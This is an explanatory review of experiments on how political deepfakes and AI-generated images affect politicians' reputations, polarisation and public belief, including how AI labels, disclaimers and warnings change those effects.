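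Participants then rated him from 1 to 7 on nine qualities, such as honesty and competence. He averaged 4.31 among those who saw the deepfake and 4.62 among those who saw the real clip, a difference of 0.31 points, or 0.30 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, that drop would move someone from the middle of the real-clip group to about its 38th percentile. With so few participants, the true difference could be from 0.06 to 0.56 points.

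On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated the party 4.46 after the deepfake and 4.76 after the real clip. That gap could easily be due to chance, but the deepfake may still have hurt the party. The experiment was too small to rule out a fall of 0.8 points, and a single question about a party gives a noisier measure than nine questions about a politician.

Few viewers realised they had watched a deepfake. Of the 84 who rated it as lacking credibility, only 12 said that someone had probably manipulated it. Many of the others complained about the politician or politics in general. Almost three-quarters of those who saw the deepfake had never heard of deepfakes, which would be much less likely today.

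The researchers also tested whether microtargeting, sending a message to people chosen for their personal characteristics, would make the deepfake more damaging. Christians rated the politician only about 0.1 points lower after the deepfake, while non-religious people rated him 0.47 points lower. The researchers had expected Christians to react worst to the joke.

The paper concludes that microtargeting can amplify a deepfake's effects. Its evidence comes from 24 people, all Christians who prayed at least once a week and had voted CDA in the past five years. The 14 who saw the deepfake rated the politician 4.72 on average, compared with 5.43 among the 10 who saw the real clip. They also rated the party lower, at 6.07 compared with 7.30. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. Under the more usual two-sided test, the result for the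 politician would not be statistically significant.

The paper's other figures are another reason for doubt. CDA voters as a whole rated the politician almost the same in both groups, at 4.89 and 4.95. If the devout ones rated him 0.71 points lower after the deepfake, the other 36 must have rated him about 0.4 points higher. In groups this small, that difference is more likely due to chance than to less devout voters enjoying the joke.

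Chance may also explain an odd result about Forum voor Democratie, a populist party that the video never mentioned. Non-religious people who saw the deepfake rated the party 4.27 out of 10, while those who saw the real clip rated it 3.03. Participants rated eight parties, and the more ratings researchers compare, the more likely they are to find a difference by chance.

### Damage from videos that viewers doubted

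A deepfake can do similar damage when viewers find it hard to believe. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) showed each of 802 Austrians one of four Facebook posts about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One post contained a genuine interview about Christian values in Europe. The other three claimed that she would welcome only Christian refugees from Ukraine. One used a false caption on the genuine clip, another used a cheapfake that spliced in her words from other interviews, and the third used a deepfake with a voice imitator.

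Viewers rated the deepfake about one point less credible than the genuine clip on a 7-point scale. (The paper prints an average of 2.37 for the deepfake, but the differences it reports fit only 2.73, so someone probably swapped two digits.) Yet people who saw the deepfake rated von der Leyen's integrity lower, at 3.54 compared with 4.06, again a difference of 0.30 standard deviations.

The cheapfake lowered von der Leyen's rating by 0.31 points and the false caption lowered it by 0.21, though either drop could be due to chance. The deepfake lowered it by 0.52, which was not reliably more than the other two, so the experiment doesn't establish that AI made the attack more harmful. The cheapfake was at least as effective as the deepfake at spreading the false claim that she favoured Christian refugees. On a 7-point scale, average agreement with that claim was 4.25 after the cheapfake, 4.01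 after the deepfake and 3.47 after the genuine clip.

Some viewers believed the video despite its low average credibility rating, and they may account for much of the fall in her integrity rating. Weikmann and colleagues found that credibility ratings did not explain the false belief about refugees, but they did not test whether those ratings explained the fall in her integrity rating.

Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues tested how deepfakes affect the politicians they target in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026) describes the experiment. More than 3,000 American and Dutch adults answered three surveys within a week in 2021, and each watched either a genuine political speech or a deepfake.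 In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, seemed to give an extreme speech against immigration.

Viewers in both countries found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine videos, but their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell. Their wider political views did not change. Americans who watched the false Pelosi speech, for example, did not become more supportive of the riot. Seeing the video twice further damaged Pelosi's reputation but did not make the speech more believable.

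Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, so an attack in September would probably hurt a candidate less on election day than one two days before the vote. Participants in an experiment also see the video only once or twice, whereas a campaign can repeat an attack or follow it with another, so the damage may last longer in a real election.

A video that people doubt may still change their opinion by leaving a bad feeling behind, as the philosopher Cailin O'Connor suggests. Doubt is also a matter of degree. A viewer who thinks there is a 20% chance that Pelosi really backed the rioters has a reason to trust her a little less, even though a survey would record that viewer as a sceptic.

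The experiments may also overstate the damage because the control group in all three watched genuine footage. If von der Leyen came across well in her real interview, the clip would have raised her ratings, and part of the 0.52-point gap would reflect that rise rather than harm from the deepfake. Another group that watched nothing would have separated the two effects.

### Why text did damage in some experiments and not in others

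*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that video matters. In an experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos implicated an innocent politician in a scandal about sex, corruption or prejudice. The videos worsened people's attitudes and emotions towards the politician and made them less willing to vote for him or her. Cheapfakes and deepfakes both did substantial damage, but text-only fakes did not.

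On damage to the candidate, this result is closer than it seems to that of the experiment by Barari and colleagues. In that experiment, invented scandals about Elizabeth Warren deceived about as many people in text as in video, but the video appears to have hurt her rating more. Nieman Lab, a news site about journalism, quotes figures from an early version of the study. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw the deepfake rated her 4.53 points lower than people who saw no scandal, and 2.94 points lower than people who read the text. The text therefore lowered her rating by only about 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

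In both experiments, video did measurable damage and text may have done none. The researchers reached different conclusions because they compared different things. Dan reports which formats harmed the politician. Barari and colleagues based their conclusion on the gap between video and text, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. One format's effect can be statistically significant and another's not, even when the difference between them is uncertain.

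The figures don't justify Nieman Lab's conclusion that people who saw the deepfake thought no worse of Warren than people who read a headline. They are consistent with the video being anywhere from about 6 points more damaging than text to very slightly less damaging.

The target probably matters as well. Dan's politician was fictitious, as Weikmann and colleagues note, so participants had no earlier opinion of the politician, whereas most Americans in 2020 had already heard a good deal about Warren. The damage to her was also fairly small. If each group had about 950 people, the published statistics imply a standard deviation of about 35 points, so the video lowered her rating by about 0.13 standard deviations, less than half the effect in the Dutch and Austrian experiments. According to WashU, the deepfake did not turn people against her significantly more than an ordinary attack ad did.

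The kind of scandal could also matter. The Warren scandals involved things she supposedly said, and an insult loses little of its force in writing. A written claim that a politician took a bribe may sound like a rumour until a video seems to confirm it. But some scandals about prejudice also depend on words, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Video does not always do more damage than text. In the larger Irish study of invented remarks about housing, the written story reduced support for the politicians more than the deepfake did. Video may help an attacker most when the politician is unfamiliar and the accusation is hard to believe without footage, but this is a guess, because no experiment has varied both factors while keeping everything else the same.

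### Explicit images and corrections

Most of these experiments used video, but still pictures can also hurt a politician. *AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians’ Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects* describes an experiment in which 1,904 Americans saw an imitation social media feed with pictures of a fictitious politician. Some participants saw sexually explicit AI-generated pictures, and others saw private or control pictures. Those who saw the explicit pictures liked the politician less, considered the politician less trustworthy and competent, and were less willing to vote for him or her.

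The pictures did more damage to male politicians than to female ones, though the researchers had expected the opposite. This result may not carry over to real campaigns, where voters already know the candidates and where women may receive far more of this abuse. The pictures did not reduce participants' own political ambition.

A fact-check may undo the damage. In Dan's experiment, a journalistic fact-check substantially reduced the harm and in some cases removed it. Petrova reports that fact-checks in the 2021 experiment made people even less likely to believe the videos but did not restore the politicians' reputations. Some participants read general tips on spotting false news before watching, but these had almost no effect.

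The viewers in 2021 already doubted what they saw, so they learned little from a correction. Dan's participants also knew nothing about the fictitious politician beyond what they learned in the experiment, so they had little reason to keep a low opinion of the politician after a fact-check. People who watched Pelosi appear to support a riot could still recall other things they disliked about her.

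### Who turns against the target

In the 2021 experiment, the politicians' ratings fell most among people who had supported them. Opponents hardly changed their ratings, mainly because they had already rated politicians such as Pelosi so low on the 100-point scale that the ratings had little room to fall.

A similar pattern appears with written claims in British politics. In both experiments in *Would I lie to you?*, participants read statements by politicians and then fact-checks of those statements. They became less willing to vote for politicians from the party they supported, but no less willing to vote for other politicians.

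Dobber and colleagues found the opposite in the Netherlands, where past CDA voters rated the politician almost the same whether or not they had seen the deepfake, while other people rated him 0.42 points lower if they had seen it. The researchers attribute this to motivated reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in a way that protects existing beliefs. For example, a loyal voter might decide that the remark was harmless.

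But only 60 participants had voted CDA, too few to rule out that the deepfake hurt the politician as much among his own voters as among everyone else. The 2021 experiment was much larger, and its false speeches were more extreme. Loyal supporters may forgive a bad joke about Christ more easily than sympathy for a riot.

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe the fake Warren scandals, as were people with more sexist attitudes. People who already oppose a candidate can be the most likely to believe a fake and still change their opinion the least, because it fits what they already thought.

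Viewers' opinions on the issue, as well as their party, can affect how they react to a deepfake. Austrians with stronger anti-immigration views did not find the deepfake of von der Leyen more credible, but they judged her more harshly after seeing it, perhaps because it showed her welcoming refugees. Weikmann and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so the finding needs to be replicated.

### How researchers measure affective polarisation

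Druckman, Green and Iyengar (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?*, describe affective polarisation as a growing dislike and distrust of people in the other party. It differs from disagreement about policy, because two neighbours can like or dislike each other whether or not they agree about taxes.

Researchers commonly measure it with ratings of the other party's members on various traits, or with a feeling thermometer, as *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) notes. A feeling thermometer asks people to rate a person or group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The party gap is then:

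party gap = rating of own party − rating of opposing party

Someone who rates their own party 80 and the other party 15 has a gap of 65. Researchers compare the average gap among people who saw a picture with the average among people who did not.

A fake can damage a politician without making people more polarised. For example, a fake video might lower a senator's rating from 80 to 72 among her supporters and from 15 to 14 among her opponents. Both groups would like her less, but the gap between them would narrow from 65 to 58 because her supporters' rating fell further. If feelings about the parties followed feelings about her, polarisation would fall.

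The gap between the parties could also widen, depending on whom viewers blame. Each row below shows one way a supporter of the senator's party might react, with invented figures.

| Reaction | Own party | Opposing party | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not seen the fake | 80 | 15 | 65 |
| Believes the fake and thinks less of own party | 72 | 15 | 57 |
| Rejects the fake and blames the opposing party for it | 80 | 5 | 75 |

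If half of the party's supporters believed the fake and half blamed the other side, the average gap would be 66, almost the same as before. An experiment that reported only the average would show no effect, even though every supporter's gap had changed.

The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party can also widen without any increase in hostility. In a survey experiment on winning and losing, Huang (2023) found that a change in affective polarisation came more from warmth towards people's own party than from dislike of the other. A flattering generated portrait of a candidate might widen the gap in this way. If it raised supporters' rating of their party from 80 to 85 and left their rating of the other party at 15, the gap would grow from 65 to 70.

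### Evidence that pictures polarise people

Few experiments seem to have shown people synthetic political pictures and then measured the gap between parties, so the best available evidence is indirect. It comes from studies of ordinary memes, news about deepfakes and other political messages.

Galipeau's *The impact of political memes* (2023) comes closest to testing these effects. Galipeau randomly assigned people to left-wing memes, right-wing memes or a control group. In a Reddit discussion of the study, a user called crazytoms2000, who identified as its author, said the memes did not directly persuade people. Compared with the control group, participants did not move towards the side whose memes they saw, and the memes did not polarise participants as a whole.

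Memes from the opposing side did polarise some people who felt close to a party. Left-wing partisans who saw right-wing memes, for example, seem to have moved further left, a backlash against the position the memes promoted. The author suggested that they were defending beliefs that mattered to them.

The backlash is plausible, but it appeared in only one part of the sample, where chance findings are more common. The explanation on Reddit also describes people moving to the left or right, and people can take a firmer political position without feeling colder towards the other party. A study of those feelings would have to ask people how they feel about the parties. Huntington, for instance, compared political memes with text-only versions in an experiment with 633 people, but measured viewers' emotions and how persuasive they thought the memes were.

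For *Campaign Deepfakes and Affective Polarization* (2025), Neyazi, Tan and Kuru ran an experiment in India using news reports instead of pictures. Reading that an opposing party's campaign was using deepfakes did not make people's feelings towards coalitions, parties or leaders more polarised.

This is evidence that voters do not punish a whole party as soon as they hear that it makes fakes. But an article about deepfakes in general may provoke less anger than a particular fake of a politician the reader admires. The result also comes from India, where parties compete in large coalitions, and may not apply to a country with two dominant parties.

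Polarisation might also depend on how hostile an attack seems. Maier proposed this explanation for political attacks in general and tested it in an online experiment with 1,081 American voters. Maier wrote that earlier evidence linking campaign attacks to affective polarisation had come only from surveys. If the explanation is right, the same meme could affect the two sides differently, because people who share it as a joke may see much less hostility in it than supporters of the mocked politician do.

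A passing emotion alone probably doesn't polarise people. *The (Null) Effects of Happiness on Affective Polarization* reports three experiments in three countries, with 3,611 people, in which making participants happy had no effect on the gap between their feelings towards their own party and towards others. In two further studies, with 2,220 people in the United States and Poland, the researchers also made participants angry or anxious, and again found no effect. But these emotions had nothing to do with politics, whereas anger at a party for faking a video of your candidate gives you a reason to dislike that party.

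Party loyalty is even harder to change. Coppock, Green and Porter (2025), in *Americans Can Imagine Changing Partisan Affiliation*, found in survey and field experiments that typical campaign messages do not change which party Americans identify with. They then asked people to imagine extraordinary events, such as one party causing an economic collapse. Even when the events favoured the opposing party, only 12% of partisans imagined switching to it. A fabricated scandal about one politician is a much weaker reason to switch, though it could still make a loyal voter less fond of the party.

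Barari and colleagues suggest that deepfakes may increase partisan polarisation. Their most relevant finding is that Republicans and Democrats disagreed about which genuine clips were real. This disagreement about facts might make partisans dislike each other's party more, but it may also result from dislike they already felt.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* summarises survey studies in which people whose feeds contain more posts from the other side tend to feel warmer towards that side. This seems to conflict with the backlash Galipeau describes, but the surveys don't settle the matter either, because people who already like the other side may choose to follow more of its supporters. The paper adds that experiments on how feeds affect partisan hostility are scarce.

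The effect of AI-generated pictures would also depend on which ones each side posts. On Instagram in 2024, Republican-leaning accounts used AI more for attacks and Democratic-leaning accounts more for praise. In Canada's 2025 election, Livernoche and colleagues flagged as AI-generated 9.2% of the images shared by right-leaning accounts and 3.9% of those from left-leaning accounts. The flagged images from the right were more often defamatory or conspiratorial.

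If attacks polarise people more than praise does, the difference would matter most for left-leaning voters who see the attacks. These voters may see more attacks than their likes and shares suggest, since Barrie and colleagues found that people opened political posts from both sides about equally. But nobody has shown such voters a random selection of these pictures and then measured their feelings about the two parties.

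## What changes when viewers know a picture is generated

After Hurricane Helene in 2024, a picture of a crying child holding a puppy in a boat spread on X, where some posts got millions of views. Many Republicans used it to criticise the Biden administration's response. Users then added a community note warning that the picture was probably AI-generated. Senator Mike Lee of Utah deleted his post, but Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee, kept hers. She wrote that it did not matter where the picture had come from, because it was "emblematic" of people's pain (Huo, *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season*, 2024).

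A picture can still affect viewers after they learn it was generated. Someone who felt angry at the government on seeing the child may still feel angry after learning that the child never existed. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. A picture can also make a point without anyone taking it for a record of a real event, as a political cartoon does. Kremer defended the picture of the child in the boat this way, as a symbol of real victims.

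When a picture is used as a symbol, fact-checkers have little to correct. Emily Vraga, a health communication researcher, gave Huo the example of posts about vaccines that show needles far larger than real ones. Telling people the true size achieves little, because they take the picture to mean that vaccines are unnatural and dangerous.

When a picture is openly artificial, the accompanying words may matter more. Nagler, an expert whom PolitiFact interviewed about the cat memes of 2024, said that if someone paired such a picture with racist rhetoric, the rhetoric would cause the harm, while the picture would mainly encourage people to share the post. But a lifelike appearance still has some effect. The art historian Ara Merjian told Huo that a comic drawing of Taylor Swift endorsing Trump would not have caused the scandal that the photorealistic fakes did.

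### Process labels and harm labels

Platforms and lawmakers mostly respond to generated pictures by labelling them. A process label, such as "AI-generated", describes how a picture was made, while a harm label warns that it could mislead. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023.

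Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated picture that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading. One post suggested that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. The control group saw the post without a label, and everyone else saw it with a label in a small banner under the picture. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, did unrelated tasks, and then rated how much they believed its claim.

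The first experiment used four labels. The "AI-Generated" label described the post as containing "media that was generated using artificial intelligence". The "Artificial", "Manipulated" and "False" labels referred to digital editing, fabrication and a review by fact-checkers. In the second experiment, a banner described the image as either altered or AI-generated, with or without a warning that the image "could mislead people".

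Every label reduced belief. In the first experiment, the AI-Generated label lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations and the Manipulated label by 0.27. The largest drop in the second experiment, 0.34, came from a label combining a notice of AI generation with the warning about misleading people. If answers follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the control group to about its 37th percentile. Together, the two pieces of text lowered belief by no more than the sum of their separate effects.

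The AI-Generated label hardly affected people's stated willingness to share, lowering it by 0.04 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.07 in the other, and either drop could be due to chance. The other three labels reduced willingness to share in the first experiment. In the second, the effects on sharing and other engagement were smaller, and many were not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust*, an experiment with AI-generated video, also found that a label made the video seem less authentic without directly changing trust in it or willingness to share it. One would expect this if many people share pictures for amusement or to support their side.

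These results may overstate the effect of labels in a real feed, where people spend less time on each post. Even in the experiment, some participants said they had not noticed the banner at first.

Participants said that all the labels helped them judge whether a post was true, although "AI-generated" describes only how the picture was made. In this experiment they could safely infer from a label that a post was misleading, because every picture was. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when that inference is unsafe by asking 1,354 people to judge true and false claims, some with AI-generated pictures and some with human-made ones.

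Labels again reduced belief in false claims with AI-generated pictures. But they also made people less willing to believe true claims with labelled pictures, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made pictures. An accurate post about flood damage could therefore lose credibility because it uses a labelled AI image, while a cheapfake, such as a genuine clip with a false caption, could gain credibility because it has no AI label.

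Gaps in labelling make this shortcut more dangerous. Several platforms look for provenance data, a signed record, stored in the file, of how it was made, but a screenshot does not keep that record. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues. The platforms labelled only 61% of test uploads that carried standard provenance signals, and 33% of a set of deepfakes that experts had identified. Anyone who took a missing label as a sign of authenticity would have accepted two-thirds of those deepfakes as real.

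### Influence that survives a warning

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether a deepfake still affects people who already know it is fake. In their first two experiments, Americans watched a one-minute video, set in a bar, in which a fictional local official named John Carter seems to admit that he took a bribe. For the control group, noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words.

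Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). Zero meant "impossible to say", the sensible answer for someone whose only evidence is a fake. The control group averaged −0.29 in the second experiment, and the other groups gave these average ratings:

| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Genuine video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
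| Deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The specific warning cut the deepfake's effect on guilt ratings from 2.43 points above the control group to 0.91, a reduction of a little over 60%. With only 34 to 48 people in each group, that percentage is uncertain. The general warning lowered guilt ratings almost as much, though it did not make people more likely to think the video was fake. Both warnings also reduced the effect of the genuine confession.

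Some people who accepted the warning still used the video as evidence. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people given the specific warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 relied on its content to conclude that Carter was guilty. The 52 gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. The third experiment used an AI-generated video of a fictional vegan influencer confessing that she had been seen eating meat. Because of the video, 88% of viewers believed the confession without a warning and 56% believed it after a specific warning.

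Some of these viewers may have only half believed the warning, because the 52 seem to include people who answered that the video was "maybe" a deepfake. The fictional setting is a more serious problem. Carter exists only in the experiment, and the confession is nearly all that participants know about him. They may have judged him as they would a film character, whom audiences call a thief although they know an actor is playing him. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this in participants' written explanations, but accept that they cannot rule it out.

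*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake in which a witness accuses a local politician of being the driver. Some of them first received a warning that the video was a flagged deepfake whose content was "likely to be false". The warning made people less inclined to think the politician guilty, but they were still more inclined to think so than people who had not seen the video.

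Part of that remaining gap may be reasonable. The control group never heard the accusation, and a claim that is only "likely" to be false could still be true. The scoring in the first experiment also widened the gap. Participants described the accident in their own words, and the researchers gave −3 to an answer that left the politician out but 0 to one that mentioned the accusation as unconfirmed. A careful viewer could therefore look more persuaded than someone in the control group. The gap remained in the second experiment, which had no written answers, so the scoring can't explain all of it.

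Spearing and colleagues suggest that a warning takes away an explanation without replacing it. Viewers who discount the accusation no longer know who was driving, and they may prefer a doubtful explanation to none. If so, a label alone should work less well than a correction that shows what happened, as the video by Nekima Levy Armstrong's husband did.

In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness as either a respected doctor or a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The deepfake still had about half as much effect on viewers who were warned and heard the socialite introduction as on viewers who heard the doctor introduction and got no warning.

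Labels may also change people's judgements more than their feelings. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that labelling the origin of faces altered viewers' brain signals linked to evaluation but not the late positive potential, a signal linked to emotional response. Looking at a labelled face is very different from following a political scandal, but the result is consistent with the response to a 2021 deepfake of Nancy Pelosi, where fact-checks reduced belief in the video without restoring her reputation.

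### Generated disasters and climate action

Climate campaigners have used AI to make pictures of floods and fires that have not happened yet. In *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, Bünzli and Eppler (2026) tested such pictures in three experiments with 2,580 Americans. Participants read a call for climate action, with or without a picture, and rated their willingness to make personal sacrifices for the climate on a 7-point scale.

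The first two experiments, with 534 and 552 people, compared text alone with a schematic picture and a highly realistic one. Realistic pictures provoked more fear, sadness, guilt and despair, and people who felt these emotions were more willing to make sacrifices. But the pictures also made people feel pressured. Those who felt pressured tended to show reactance, a mixture of anger and counter-arguing, and to be less willing to make sacrifices. The two responses roughly cancelled out, and realistic pictures did not reliably make people more willing to make sacrifices than text alone did.

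In the third experiment, 1,494 people saw the text alone, the text with a realistic picture, or the text with the same picture labelled as "created by artificial intelligence". The researchers asked those who saw the unlabelled picture whether they thought it was a photograph.

| What participants saw | Average willingness to make sacrifices |
|---|---|
| Text alone | 4.8 |
| Unlabelled picture, taken for a photograph | 4.9 |
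| Unlabelled picture, suspected of being AI or unsure | 4.3 |
| Picture labelled as AI | 4.6 |

The picture raised negative emotions by about 1.1 points in all three picture groups, so knowing that the flood was artificial did not make it less upsetting. But people who suspected AI or read the label, unlike those who took the picture for a photograph, trusted the sender about 0.6 points less than people who saw only text. Suspicion and labels also roughly doubled the feeling of pressure.

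The paper's title attributes the fall in support to suspicion, but participants were not randomly assigned to be suspicious. People who dislike climate campaigns may be quicker to call a campaign's picture fake, and they would have been less willing to make sacrifices anyway. A fairer comparison includes everyone who saw the unlabelled picture, whether or not they took it for a photograph. Only 148 people did. If the three groups started out about equal in size, roughly 360 did not, and the average for the whole group was about 4.5.

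Average support was 0.3 points lower with the picture than with text alone, with a margin of error of about 0.2, so the picture probably reduced support in this experiment. In the first experiment, average support was 0.3 points higher with a realistic picture than with text alone, though that difference could be due to chance. The three experiments give campaigners little reason to use such pictures, but they do not establish that the pictures usually backfire.

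The label made little difference. The labelled group averaged 4.6, close to the 4.5 for everyone who saw the picture without a label. It scored lower than the group that saw only text, but that difference could be due to chance. For a campaign that has already decided to use a generated picture, disclosure seems to have done no harm here, perhaps because most viewers were suspicious anyway.

### Who pays for a disclaimer

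Political sponsors may have more to lose. In 2024, Scott Brennen and his team at New York University's Center on Technology Policy tested the disclaimers that Michigan and Florida require. About a thousand people took part, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Each saw two ads for fictional county commission candidates, with either state's label or none. Brennen described the results in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024).

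Michigan's label states that the video "has been manipulated by technical means" and shows speech or conduct that never occurred. Florida's label says that all or part of the video was made with generative artificial intelligence. People who saw Michigan's wording tended to think of ordinary video editing, much like people who saw no label.

The labels made candidates seem less trustworthy and less appealing, though the effects were small, partly because many viewers did not notice them. Viewers marked down candidates from their own party and those with no clear party, but not those from the other party. Brennen thinks viewers already rated opponents too low for a label to make much difference. The penalty could still matter, because campaigns often use ads to raise money and get their own supporters to vote.

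Labelling an attack ad lowered viewers' ratings of the attacker but didn't raise their ratings of the target. Without a label, viewers rated the two candidates about equally. Because the comparison was between labelled and unlabelled ads, it doesn't show whether the attack itself damaged the target, only that the label didn't repair any damage.

A study by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants separated the effect of an AI disclaimer from the effect of AI footage. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes two versions of an ad for a fictional mayoral candidate, one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions and one with no AI content. Some viewers saw the words "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence". Approval fell sharply when the disclaimer appeared, and viewers became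 more mistrustful even when the ad contained no AI.

The consultants have an interest in this result, since many of them use AI and would prefer looser rules. But the finding agrees with Brennen's and with 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, summarised by LeeYouk, in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The consultants' study also found that many viewers missed the disclaimer when it was in small type, and that larger type reduced trust. Sponsors who must disclose therefore have a reason to make the disclaimer as small as the law allows.

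The wording of state labelling laws may add to the penalty. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that nearly all of these laws apply only to "materially deceptive" uses. A campaign that adds the label may seem to be admitting deception, and one that leaves it off can argue that the ad was satire. Axios reported such a dispute in New York, where Democrats asked election officials to investigate a Republican campaign for governor over an unlabelled AI ad. Participants in Brennen's experiment liked this kind of law least. They preferred either labels on every use of AI in political ads or a ban on deceptive uses.

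Sponsors have little incentive to disclose that an ad uses AI. A sponsor who discloses faces a small penalty from everyone who notices, while one who stays silent is penalized only if someone exposes the ad. Most AI ads in the 2026 midterms carried no disclaimer. Explaining why a picture is artificial might reduce the penalty. In a study by Li and Lu that LeeYouk cites, people responded better to generated news images when the stated purpose was to protect someone's privacy than when it was to save money.

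### Where a label makes a difference

A label protects viewers best when they would otherwise take a picture as evidence that something happened. The altered photograph of Levy Armstrong could damage her only by convincing viewers that she had really wept, or by leaving a bad impression whatever they believed. An accurate, visible label would have removed the reason to believe she had wept, but perhaps not the bad impression.

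Knowing the source matters less for written arguments than for pictures. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to that effect, although 92% of the people who saw one believed it.

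*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports the same pattern in conversations with chatbots, where an AI label did not reduce persuasion. Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who talked to an unlabelled chatbot and by 13.1 among those who saw the label, nearly all of whom remembered it. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce persuasion.

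Many political pictures are both evidence and argument. The picture of the child in the boat seemed to document one victim's suffering, but it also expressed a complaint about the government. A label undermines the picture as evidence without affecting the complaint. On an openly artificial ad, such as Josh Gottheimer's boxing match with Trump, a label gives viewers no new information and so protects nobody, but the sponsor might still suffer the penalty for disclosing.

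Viewers can check an unlabelled picture with a detection tool. In *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, Farooq and de Vreese (2026) showed 292 people in Britain a mixture of AI-generated and other disinformation images. Participants judged realistic AI images authentic more often than less realistic ones, but were less confident in those judgements. The researchers then gave them a detection tool's verdict. How much participants relied on it depended on how realistic the image was and how confident they already felt, so even a correct verdict will not persuade everyone.

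The tool in that experiment was always correct. Real tools are less reliable. For example, Google gave contradictory verdicts on the picture of Levy Armstrong weeping.

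## Whether pictures decide which issues the public thinks about

Agenda setting concerns which issues people consider important, regardless of what they believe or want done about them, so it can persist after a picture is labeled or corrected. A viewer who learns that AI made a picture of a flood may stop believing the flood happened but keep thinking about the climate. Agenda setting can also affect an election without changing anyone's opinion. Someone who prefers Republicans on immigration and Democrats on health care may vote according to which issue is on their mind.

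Researchers established agenda setting with ordinary news stories. The evidence that a picture can do it without a story is much thinner.

### From voter surveys to altered newscasts

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw carried out the founding study in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 registered but undecided voters what concerned them most, leaving aside what politicians were saying, and compared the answers with how much attention each issue got in the news that reached the town. The two rankings matched closely. In their 1972 paper, they argued that readers learn how much importance to attach to an issue from how much information a story contains and where it appears.

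Researchers often measure such a match with a rank correlation, where n is the number of issues:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Most studies that compare news and public priorities find correlations of 0.5 or more. Identical rankings would score 1, and unrelated ones about 0. If the news ranks five issues in the order economy, war, crime, immigration, health, and the public puts war ahead of the economy and health ahead of immigration, four issues are each one place out. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/120, or 0.8. For the 1960s as a whole, the correlation between news magazine coverage and answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem was 0.78.

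A correlation between news coverage and public concern can't show which influences the other. Editors may cover what their readers already worry about, and a war will worry both editors and readers. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe mixed evidence that coverage influences concern, with the strongest evidence for issues outside people's daily experience. People notice inflation when they shop, but most know about a foreign war only from the news.

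In the early 1980s the political scientists Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder used experiments to test whether news coverage shapes the public's priorities or follows them. Over a week, residents of New Haven, Connecticut, watched what they believed was the previous evening's network news. The researchers had altered the recordings so that randomly chosen viewers saw extra stories about weaknesses in American defence. Among those viewers, defence rose from sixth to second in a list of eight problems. The experiments show that television news can set priorities, though the groups were small. They don't show how much the pictures contributed, because each added story combined footage with a reporter's words and an anchor's introduction.

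### What a photograph adds to a story

Wayne Wanta studied that question in a 1988 experiment on dominant photographs, the largest on a newspaper page. *A Clearer Picture* (Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2015) cites the experiment as evidence that a picture can make an issue stand out and so move it up the public agenda. But readers may also take a large photograph, like a large headline, as a sign that the newspaper's editors consider the story important. Most pictures in an Instagram feed are about the same width, so the size of a generated picture there doesn't signal importance, though a high number of likes might.

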